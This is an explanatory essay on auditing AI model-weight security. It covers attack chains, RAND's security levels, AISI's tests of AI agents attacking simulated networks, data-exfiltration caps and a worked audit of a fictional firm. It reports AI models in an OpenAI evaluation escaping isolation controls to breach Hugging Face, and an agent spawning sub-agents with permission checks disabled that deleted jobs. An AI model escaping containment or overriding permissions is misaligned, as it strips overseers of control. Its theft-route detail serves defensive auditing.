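These are much the same weaknesses that CISA found at very different organisations. They also seem to persist. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". This doesn't prove that the banks have failed to improve, because the regulators may test different firms each year and the testers may be getting better.

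The regulators warn that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. They suggest that firms plan repairs in stages, based on how much each stage will reduce the risk, and then check that the repairs work. This would help when an attack path is divided among four teams that each grade their own fault, because someone would have to show that the path was closed.

They also strongly encourage firms to use different testers each time. The federal agency's experience supports this advice. Its defenders were used to catching the particular techniques of internal red teams, and CISA's unfamiliar techniques got past nearly all their detection.

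The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank developed with national central banks. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required financial firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led tests, normally at least once every three years. A firm tested once every three years would need almost three decades to collect ten results.

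### AI agents as attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. Some of its tests are separate puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But a model that solves individual puzzles could still be unable to join steps into a full attack, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones.

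Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's next results, in May.

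A model that gets slightly better at each step of a 32-step attack can become much better at completing the whole attack. If every step were equally hard and independent, finishing 30 percent of the time would require a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. Finishing 60 percent of the time would require about 98.4 percent per step. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

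Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent, and six with a rate between about 26 and 88 percent, so these results alone don't prove that the newer version was better. But it also completed AISI's other simulated network, an industrial one called Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Now that both networks have been completed, AISI needs harder ones to tell the strongest models apart.

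AISI's networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders, they lacked common defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI also gave the models access to the network, so the tests didn't measure whether they could break in. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, AISI limited how much text each model could process per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

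CISA's tests give some idea of how much the lack of defenders matters. At the federal agency, a fault in one of the red team's tools caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it as unusual. A noisy AI agent might have gone unnoticed there too. The same agent might not have got far against the water utility, which isolated machines within minutes. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, according to an investigation that the research organisation METR published in August.

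### What cheaper attacks do to minor findings

When auditors give a fault a low rating because an attacker would also need several others, they are partly assuming that combining faults takes skilled work and that few attackers will bother. AI agents make that work easier.

Suppose one company in 50 has a certain exploitable chain of minor faults, and an attacker who completes the chain gains $100,000. An attempt against a randomly chosen company is worth $2,000 on average. If the attempt takes a specialist 20 hours at $200 an hour, it costs $4,000 and isn't worthwhile. If an AI agent can do the same work for $100, the attacker can try 50 companies for $5,000, with a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

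The faults have not changed, but a sensible attacker now tries a chain that used to take too much effort. Ratings that depend on the attacker's effort therefore need regular review. A fault that does not help an attacker get further can keep its low rating, however easy it is to test.

For model weights, this argument applies mainly to attackers with less money. A hostile government could already afford specialists to steal an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper agents let poorer groups attempt the same kind of theft, and let well-funded attackers try more routes at once. More attempts also give defenders more chances to detect an attack, so the advantage will be smaller wherever someone reads and acts on the alerts.

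Defenders can also use agents to search for attack paths. A company that now pays for one red-team exercise a year might be able to run many automated attempts after every important change to its network. Human testers would then have more time for paths that agents handle badly, such as persuading an employee in person.

### One path found, and none found

A successful test proves that a path existed, but not that it was the only one. CISA's team found two separate ways into the federal agency. If the team had found only the unpatched web server, the agency could have patched the server and still been open to phishing.

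Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many paths remain. Suppose one team finds six paths into Fernhollow, the other finds five, and two of these are the same. The second team found two of the first team's six, so it seems to find about a third of all paths. If its five are a third of the total, there are about 15:

6 × 5 / 2 = 15

Together the teams found nine different paths, so by this estimate about six remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones they catch again. For attack paths, the estimate is probably too low because both teams will tend to find the easy paths, just as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. This overlap makes the teams look more thorough than they are.

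A failed test is harder to interpret. Suppose each attempt independently has the same probability p of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts that all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Approximation, 3/n |
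|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One failed red-team exercise is therefore compatible with almost any success rate. Even ten failures can't rule out a success rate of up to 26 percent. Opus 4.6 failed to finish AISI's network in all ten of its attempts, but that 26 percent limit applies only to the same model on the same network. It doesn't limit how often a stronger model could succeed, and Mythos Preview soon finished the network in three of ten attempts.

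The bound also requires the attempts to be independent, which they rarely are. If one team sends ten phishing emails carrying the same malicious program, and one security product blocks it every time, the ten failures are closer to one result than to ten. At the infrastructure operator, phishing failed because of a product the team hadn't prepared for. An attacker who learned about that product could have tested against it beforehand.

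The attempts must also be comparable. Between annual tests, an organisation's network and staff change, and attackers learn new techniques. Repeating the attempts within a few days avoids most of this problem. This is easy on a simulated network, but the simulation has to match the real network closely enough for the results to apply to it.

Testers work under limits that real attackers ignore. They need permission to enter a partner's or supplier's systems, they can't bribe or threaten staff, and they must avoid damaging anything the business needs. They also run out of time, as CISA's team did at the multi-site organisation. When testers fail to reach their target, a company that wants to rely on that result needs to know which of these limits stopped them, because an attacker can take more time more easily than they can defeat a control.

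For the same reason, a record of how far the testers got is more useful than a pass or fail. If the multi-site organisation had reported only that CISA's team failed to enter either target, readers would not have known how close the team came.

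## What do RAND's security levels require of controls in combination?

A test result means little until a company decides which attackers it needs to stop. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skills and existing access, and defines one security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; skilled hackers who attack at random |
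| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Individual hackers; capable groups with a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacking groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

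Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND considers the minimum for reaching it. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND drew them up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A company that had implemented every item for SL3 therefore couldn't claim, on that basis alone, to be safe from a criminal syndicate.

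### From separate scores to lists of measures

To assign measures to levels, RAND had experts score its 38 attack vectors from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. A measure against a vector usually appears at the lowest level where the vector scored above 1 for that level's class of attacker. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs specific measures against them only at SL4 or SL5.

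These scores leave out attackers' ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together", in RAND's words, but they reflect chains in a limited way. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain, and the scores account for whether the attacker can carry out any attacks that must come first.

An analyst therefore can't rate a chain by multiplying the scores of its steps. Suppose half of attackers can take over an engineer's laptop, and 80 percent of those can then use the engineer's key. The score for using the key would reflect the 40 percent of attackers who manage both. Multiplying that by the 50 percent who can take over the laptop would count the laptop step twice and give 20 percent.

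Attack chains influenced RAND's benchmarks mainly through the experts' judgement. RAND consulted the experts repeatedly and revised the lists to account for interactions between measures and the need for several layers of defence. It didn't use a strict formula, so outsiders can't check which chains the experts considered.

### Rules about every route

Many entries in the benchmarks concern a single control, such as a screen that locks after 60 seconds. An auditor can check others only by looking at how several parts of the system fit together:

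| Level | Requirement | Combination it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | The rules for storing weights apply to every copy, and the company either prevents stray copies or regularly searches for them | A strong main store and a weak copy elsewhere |
| SL3 | Every route from a public space to the machines has at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints | A guarded front door and an open side door |
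| SL3 | At least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass the approval | One dishonest employee and a way around the check |
| SL4 | A set time, such as 24 hours, passes before anyone can approve a change to the code that handles the weights | An attacker who controls two employees' computers overnight |

The last rule addresses a weakness in the two-person approval rule above it. An attacker who has taken over two people's laptops can propose a change from one and approve it from the other, and the delay gives colleagues time to notice.

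The rule about copies would have mattered most at Fernhollow. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights despite otherwise comprehensive security if less secure copies exist. SL2 forbids copying the weights as an arbitrary file to an arbitrary file system, and Fernhollow's backup was roughly that kind of copy. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Even authorised staff work with the weights through restricted software and can't read them directly.

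Fernhollow's build role would therefore break the SL3 rules even if the records of who approved it were complete, but the auditor would have to find the backup before they could establish this.

RAND makes the same point about categories of attack. Better protection against malicious software doesn't make up for weak protection against bribery or burglary, because a thief could reach the weights through any one of the three.

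### Independent layers

From SL3 upwards, RAND also requires independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would remain secure even if attackers had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system.

Independence in RAND's sense differs from statistical independence. Two alarms that each miss half of all intruders are statistically independent if their misses are unrelated. But neither is an independent layer in RAND's sense, because nobody could reasonably believe that either one alone would keep the weights secure.

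Layers can also pass RAND's test and still fail together. Suppose Fernhollow buys two login systems from different companies, and both contain the same free software library, which has a flaw the testers don't know about. Testers who fully control the first system but can't get past the second will count the second as independent, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can get past both. The test can expose a shared administrator or key, but it can easily miss an unknown shared weakness like this one.

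RAND's rule, which counts any failed layer as a failure of the system, is stricter than common audit practice. Under it, an auditor could not excuse a weakness in Fernhollow's laptops by pointing to the vault, or a weakness in the vault by pointing to the laptops, as happened in the earlier audit file.

The rule also gives a company a reason to declare only as many layers as its security level requires, because extra layers make the weights safer but a failed review more likely. If each layer independently has a 10 percent chance of failing a review, a company with two layers passes 81 percent of the time (0.9²), one with four passes 66 percent of the time, and one with eight passes only 43 percent of the time.

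RAND wants several layers because attackers may have zero-days or methods that defenders haven't thought of. As with k-zero-day safety, extra layers help against such attackers only if getting past each one requires a different flaw.

### Can eight independent layers exist?

The answer depends on what it means for a layer to "remain secure". It could mean only that the layer itself is not breached, in which case a firewall would qualify even if a thief carried the disks out of the building. A stricter reading, that the layer keeps the weights safe on its own, fits better with RAND's aim of surviving the loss of every other layer.

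On the demanding reading, each layer must block every route to the weights, so each is a cut set. If the layers have no steps in common, the attacker must overcome a different obstacle for each one, whichever route they take. This gives a simple limit:

number of independent layers ≤ number of steps in the attacker's shortest route

Fernhollow's path has five arrows, so it can hold at most five independent layers unless the company adds obstacles that lengthen it. An insider who already works on the build servers has only two steps left. SL3 and higher levels must also stop insiders, so these shorter routes set the limit on layers.

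Most familiar safeguards also fail the demanding reading when they stand alone:

| Safeguard | What it could stop without help | How a thief could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, with the keys inside the processor | Theft of the disks | Take control of the processor while it uses the weights |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Fast copying over the network, even by an administrator | Carry the disks out |
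| Guards, locked doors and searches | Removal of the disks | Copy the weights over the network |
| Approval by several people | One dishonest employee | Recruit a second employee or find a flaw in the approval software |

A company could combine the guards with the limit on outgoing data, since each covers the other's main gap, but the two safeguards would then form only one layer. Eight layers might therefore need 16 or more major safeguards, with separate staff and suppliers. Even then, the layers would be hard to separate completely, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them and the same few executives can probably order changes to every layer.

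In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest class.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task, protecting and running models that have already been trained. The SL5 facilities it proposes strictly separate the parts of the system and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They also rely on formal methods, which check mathematically that a design behaves as specified. RAND says organisations can build such facilities today with proven technologies. Training a model and studying its weights probably require more people and more kinds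 of access, so a company could have one of these facilities and still be far from SL5 elsewhere.

### How much data can leave

A limit on outgoing data works against many different attack chains, because it applies however the thief reached the weights. But the limit has to cover the total amount sent, since small permitted outputs can add up. RAND gives the example of a program that reads out a single weight. Each use reveals almost nothing, but someone could run the program repeatedly until they had the whole model.

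At SL3, RAND suggests three ways for staff to work with the weights. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns text. They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Or they can run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out.

RAND illustrates the last option with two different limits. One is a total cap of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. The other is a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with no more than, for example, 50 accounts. For a model of 1 TB (1,000 GB), these allow up to

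0.01 × 1,000 GB = 10 GB a year

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year

Together, the quotas allow 60 times as much as the cap. The model would have to be at least 60 TB for all 50 researchers to use their full quotas without exceeding 1 percent.

Servers that each stay within their own limit can also exceed a total cap together when a company adds servers. RAND's example server can send out 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year. Three such servers could send out about 10.5 GB a year, which is above the cap for a 1 TB model.

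To pool the quotas, an attacker would need control of all 50 accounts or the cooperation of their users. Each account would have to copy a different part of the weights, and the attacker would then have to collect and reassemble the parts. The copying would also have to go unnoticed for months. Taking over the accounts one by one would give the security team many chances to detect the attack. But a flaw in the account management system, or an administrator who can raise the quotas, could give the attacker all of them at once.

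The attacker may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models can still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, that reduces 1 TB to 250 GB. Many models are also made up of specialised parts, called experts, and a thief who stole only a quarter of the weights might still gain dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, and preferably even smaller.

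| Amount the thief needs | Under the 10 GB total cap | With one researcher's quota | With all 50 quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1,000 GB | 100 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4-bit version, 250 GB | 25 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| With RAND's minimum buffer, 100 GB | 10 years | 8 years | 2 months |

With the buffer, the total cap still gives good protection, but the pooled quotas give little. A company could tighten the quotas so that all 50 together allowed only 1 percent of the effective size each year. That would be 1 GB between them, or 20 MB per researcher, which might be too little for some kinds of research.

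At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection between the protected site and the outside world. The company enforces it with hardware, such as cables that can carry only a little data, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. RAND suggests a cap of 5 percent of the model's size a year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model, but says that setting it accurately needs more research. The SL3 cap is tighter, at 1 percent, but applies to only some of the ways to use the weights.

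One option at SL5 is an isolated network that lets out at most 50 GB a month in any form, including on drives or paper. That is 600 GB a year, the same as the pooled quotas at SL3. But each storage device can hold at most 1 percent of the weights, and several people must review and approve everything that leaves, so the protection depends heavily on the reviewers.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. The thief who copied LastPass's backups had 34 days. A cap of 10 GB a year would have limited the theft to less than 1 GB in that time, so a cap can help against theft over a network.

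The burden is easiest to see at a company that sells access to its model. Suppose the model writes a billion words a day for customers, at six bytes per word. That comes to about 2,200 GB a year, more than twice the size of a 1 TB model and 44 times the SL4 cap. The company could divide the work among 44 sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. But an attacker who got into all of them could take a different part of the model from each.

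### A control set for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a more formal version of one level. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to address 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND calls it a standardised framework and designed it so that companies could introduce the controls gradually over six to 12 months.

Like Fernhollow's controls, these could each work as intended and still leave a chain open.

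The order also matters when a company introduces controls gradually. If it introduces them at a steady rate over 12 months and leaves the one that closes the easiest path to the weights until last, that path would still be open after 11 months, with about 92 percent of the controls in place. A company that knew its attack paths could close the easiest ones first.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) deal with combinations more directly in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, so that companies can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they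 choose to.

In their design, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a larger network that has no outside connections. The enclaves run only code the company has tested and signed. Signed code could still leak the weights through what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, which combines operations the company has individually authorised.

For example, one operation might load some weights into a chip's working memory, another might convert the contents of that memory into text, and a third might return text to a user. Each has a legitimate purpose, but run in that order they send those weights to the user. McCullough's components were similarly secure on their own but not when connected.

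Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, or engineers could merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak the weights, either alone or together. Merging leaves fewer combinations to check, since a hundred operations can form 10,000 ordered pairs, counting repeats, while ten can form only 100. Current AI chips lack protection against composition attacks, and the draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for work such as training.

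The draft also requires a hardware limit on how much data can leave each enclave, as a last defence if other measures fail, but it doesn't set a figure. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff need to take out. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues say, a company needs other controls. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. The limit doesn't cover this route, so the route's safety depends on the encryption and the people who handle the media.

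To reduce common-cause failures, data travelling between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. This protects the data if only one device has a flaw, but less so if both suppliers make the same mistake, as programmers at different universities did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether even several such devices in a row can protect a long-distance connection from a hostile state.

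Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must have passed the strictest vetting. Requiring two people partly makes up for the limits of the vetting, since private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can. But the two safeguards aren't fully independent, because a hostile state that can get one agent through the vetting may be able to get a second through in the same way.

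The draft doesn't repeat RAND's requirement for eight independent layers. Thiergart and colleagues left many other necessary measures for later versions, so the omission doesn't mean that they reject the requirement.

The draft is a supplement to NIST's catalogue, so companies that already use the catalogue can adopt the draft more easily. But it places the rule against composition attacks inside a single control, on verifying that code is authentic. An auditor could confirm that every program has a valid signature and mark the control as met without examining what the programs can do together.

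## How could an audit of weight protection test for chains?

An AI developer can publish a list of its security controls, explain how they work as layers, or report what happened when testers tried to steal the weights. Only the test results show directly whether the testers found a path to the weights. The public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI discussed below describe many controls and make some claims about layers, but they include few such test results.

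### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company protects weights under its own standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. It names six attack vectors and sorts them by phase. The phases outline an attack chain in which attackers get in through employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins or cloud services, then expand their privileges, then take the weights out. But Anthropic matches its controls to individual vectors, so a reader can't trace one complete route and see which controls an attacker would meet.

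One of the more than 100 controls Anthropic added for ASL-3 limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this limit preliminary, but expected it eventually to make undetected theft very difficult "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". This is close to RAND's idea of an independent layer. An auditor could test the limit by giving a red team broad control of those systems and measuring how much data the team could get out.

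Anthropic also reports that red teams simulated attacks and that outside auditors suggested important improvements to an early design. It doesn't give the red teams' goals, starting points or results, so readers can't tell whether anyone started from an employee's laptop and tried to reach the weights. Anthropic also reports that 5.2 percent of its employees work on security, which meets its target of roughly 5 to 10 percent. An auditor could confirm that figure quickly without learning anything about attack paths.

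Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on weights. Suppose Fernhollow had installed all ten before the attacker wrote to Ines.

| Control | Effect on Fernhollow's attacker |
|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the theft, if the limit covers the build servers |
| Second employee's approval for access to weights | Stops the theft, if the rule covers the backup |
| Only approved programs on staff devices | Blocks the program that Ines opened |
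| Hardware security keys | None, because Ines had already logged in |
| Logins only from approved devices | None, because Ines's laptop was approved |
| Ban on storing weights outside the protected area | Prevents the stray backup |
| Hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Little, because each new job takes on the build role again |
| Separation between networks | Little, because Ines needs to reach the build service |
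| Central monitoring | Might reveal the transfer, if someone reacts in time |
| Privileged requests only from approved network locations | None, because the requests came from the build servers |

Either the storage ban or the list of approved programs would probably have been enough. The approval rule and the limit on outgoing data work only where they are applied, and Fernhollow might have applied neither to its build servers because it thought they held only code.

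A reader needs to know where each control applies and who is exempt from it. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Its August 2026 risk report lists ten controls but redacts the caveats on six without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Six minor caveats might not matter much if they concern unrelated controls, but they could matter a great deal if they all affect the same path, and an outsider can't tell which is the case.

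Anthropic has published numbers for one part of its monitoring. In February 2026, an AI supervisor checked some of the actions that Claude took while writing code for employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second model discarded common false alarms, and a researcher reviewed summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic didn't evaluate the second model. The chance of catching a harmful action is

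P(supervisor checks it) × P(supervisor flags it) × P(second model keeps it) × P(researcher recognises it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 91 percent figure covers only the second term. If the other three were 50, 80 and 80 percent, the system would catch about 29 percent of harmful actions. Someone could measure the whole system by planting simulated attacks in ordinary traffic and counting how many a researcher eventually reports.

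OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and blocking safeguards as defence in depth across a model's life, but these layers mainly contain models or prevent misuse rather than protect weights. SC Media reports that OpenAI has also said it will work with red-teaming organisations to find gaps that well-resourced adversaries could exploit, though an audit would still need the results of those tests.

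The clearest public evidence of how OpenAI's defences work together came from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the models involved, which ran with reduced safeguards and had no instructions to target Hugging Face, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The incident was in effect an unplanned end-to-end test of those defences. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the models could have reached any weights.

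OpenAI then reduced standing privileges, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, tightened network restrictions and introduced continuous security testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Removing privileges and shared services can close many attack paths at once, including some that the models never used.

### Choosing the attackers and finding every copy

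An audit that tests for attack chains starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "no criminal group or ordinary employee can copy Fernhollow's weights". To test the claim, the auditor needs to know which attackers it covers and where the weights are.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. They exclude state programmes that specifically target the company, for example "through novel attack chains or insider compromise". They also exclude about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry as a whole. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company names RAND's SL4 and wants protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

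The exclusion of insiders could easily lead an auditor to overlook attacks through employees' laptops. If Ines stole the weights herself, she might fall outside the standard. A criminal who took over her laptop would have the same access but would be covered, because Anthropic's list of attack vectors includes compromised employee devices. The auditor should therefore test what someone could do from the laptop of each employee with access to the weights, even when the audit doesn't cover dishonest employees.

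Next, the auditor looks for copies of the weights in every storage bucket, backup service, research cluster and outside cloud. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through three cloud companies. A developer in that position probably has weights in several companies' data centres, so an audit of only its own network would miss most of the copies.

The auditor can measure how thorough the search is. Suppose someone outside the search team hides 20 harmless files that look like weights, and the team finds 18. If real copies are equally easy to find, the team has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. With three stray copies, the chance of missing at least one is

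1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 percent.

At Fernhollow, the search turns up the backup. Its existence alone is a serious finding under RAND's rules on copies, although the auditor doesn't yet know who can reach it.

### Building the graph and checking for missing arrows

The auditor then builds an attack graph from exported permissions, reader lists and firewall rules. These exports should come directly from the systems that enforce the rules, because a team's summary may leave out anything the team has forgotten.

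The graph should include AI agents, which can hold permissions much as employees do. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring records to confirm this. A graph of only employees' accounts would have missed these connections.

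Testers can look for missing arrows by trying to make connections that the graph shows as blocked. Random checks don't help much. Suppose Fernhollow has 1,000 machines and the graph shows 900,000 blocked connections. If testers try 300 at random and none of them connect, up to 1 percent of the 900,000 could still be open, which would mean 9,000 missing arrows.

It is better to concentrate on connections near the weights. If 20 machines can read them, the other 980 could connect to those machines in at most

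980 × 20 = 19,600 ways

A program could try all of these in one night. Testers could then do the same for the machines that can reach the 20. This won't reveal connections made through people or stolen credentials, but it makes an error in the last steps of a path much less likely.

Fernhollow's graph has a path from Ines's laptop to the backup, so the company fails the audit. It deletes the backup, limits the build role, and changes the outbound rule to name its own account at the cloud provider. The auditor then rebuilds the graph and finds that the path is gone.

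### Testing each layer with the others broken

Fernhollow now keeps its weights only in the guarded store, and claims two independent layers:

- **Encryption:** the store releases the decryption key only after two employees approve.
- **A limit on removal:** the firewall allows 10 GB a year to leave the store, and guards search everyone who leaves the server room.

Before testing for chains, the auditor lists what each layer depends on, including its login system, administrators, suppliers, logs and any settings it shares with other layers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its feedback contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what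 they would have flagged. An auditor who had listed the settings behind each safeguard could have seen that one of them disabled both the blocking and the logging.

To test Fernhollow's encryption, the auditor gives the testers Ines's laptop and an unlimited route out of the store. They can't get a second approval and never obtain the key. To test the firewall's limit on removal, the auditor gives them full control of the approval system, including the account of its administrator, Omar. They find that Omar's account can also raise the limit, so this second layer fails, even though no control has malfunctioned and the graph shows no path from Ines's laptop. Fernhollow replaces the firewall limit with a hardware device that only a different team can change.

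This method needs one test per layer, because a layer that holds when all the others have failed should also hold when fewer have. With eight layers, that means eight tests instead of the 255 needed to test every combination of broken layers.

An auditor also has to judge some safeguards together. An alarm is useful only if someone can stop the theft before the attacker has taken enough, so

speed limit × time needed to stop the transfer < amount worth stealing

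OpenAI's monitoring of its models offers a realistic response time. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects teams to pause a likely serious violation if they can't rule it out within another 30. If Fernhollow took the same hour to stop a theft, a thief could copy 450 GB over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. To keep the loss below 10 GB, Fernhollow would need to limit the connection to about 22 megabits per second. An auditor who approved the alarm and the speed limit separately could miss how much a thief could copy before the response. The calculation assumes the transfer sets off the alarm at the start, so Fernhollow still needs its annual limit to stop a slow theft.

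Approval by a second person needs a realistic test too. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that when Claude asks employees to approve its commands, their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so employees become less careful. The same could happen to someone who approves access to weights. An auditor can't tell from approval records whether the approvers read the requests. To test this, the auditor could mix plausible but unjustified requests with real ones and count how many of the unjustified ones the approvers reject.

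### Giving the testers full information

In a white-box test, the red team receives the designs, settings, source code and attack graph in advance. This saves time the testers would otherwise spend learning about the network, and gives them knowledge a patient attacker might eventually acquire. They can then concentrate on whatever is missing from the graph.

Fernhollow's testers notice in the source code that when a server running the model crashes, it writes its memory to a diagnostics bucket so that engineers can find the fault. That memory contains decrypted weights. The search for copies found none in the bucket because it deletes its files after a week and no server had crashed recently. The company had exempted the crash files from the limit on outgoing data so that repairs wouldn't have to wait. Forty engineers can read the bucket, and an attacker on any of their laptops could cause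 a few crashes and collect the model in pieces.

Both layers fail because the encryption doesn't protect the weights once they are in memory, and the limit doesn't apply to the exempted transfer. Fernhollow keeps the crash files inside the guarded store and removes the exemption. The auditor adds a rule to the graph that treats any file a service writes from memory as a possible copy of the weights.

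### Rating the path and repeating the audit

The auditor reports each path as one finding, rates its severity by what the path leads to, and makes one senior person responsible for closing it, so that Fernhollow can't split it into minor faults again.

Once a repair closes the path, some of the other faults may deserve a low rating. The auditor records the reason for that rating in a form that a program can check, such as "low while the build role cannot read weights". If somebody later lets the build role read weights, the program raises the rating.

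| Stage | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original audit | Three controls meet their requirements | Pass |
| Search and graph | A path from Ines's laptop to the backup | Fail |
| Layer tests, after repairs | Omar's account controls both layers | Fail |
| White-box test, after more repairs | Crash files bypass both layers | Fail |
| Retest | Both layers hold and the testers find no path in 20 days | No path found for these attackers on this date |

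The last verdict is deliberately narrower than "pass". It would no longer apply if Fernhollow had to defend against a hostile state, or if another team made a new copy the following week.

### Secrecy and what the public can know

The complete audit file would be a good guide to stealing the weights. The auditor could keep it on Fernhollow's premises, on machines with no outside connection, and let reviewers read it there. The company should also protect the file as carefully as the weights until it has fixed every weakness the file describes.

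Companies have good reasons to redact some details. Anthropic's August report describes specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, partly to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, as ai.rud.is explains. A future model could otherwise learn how to avoid its monitors. But redaction also hides problems that would embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

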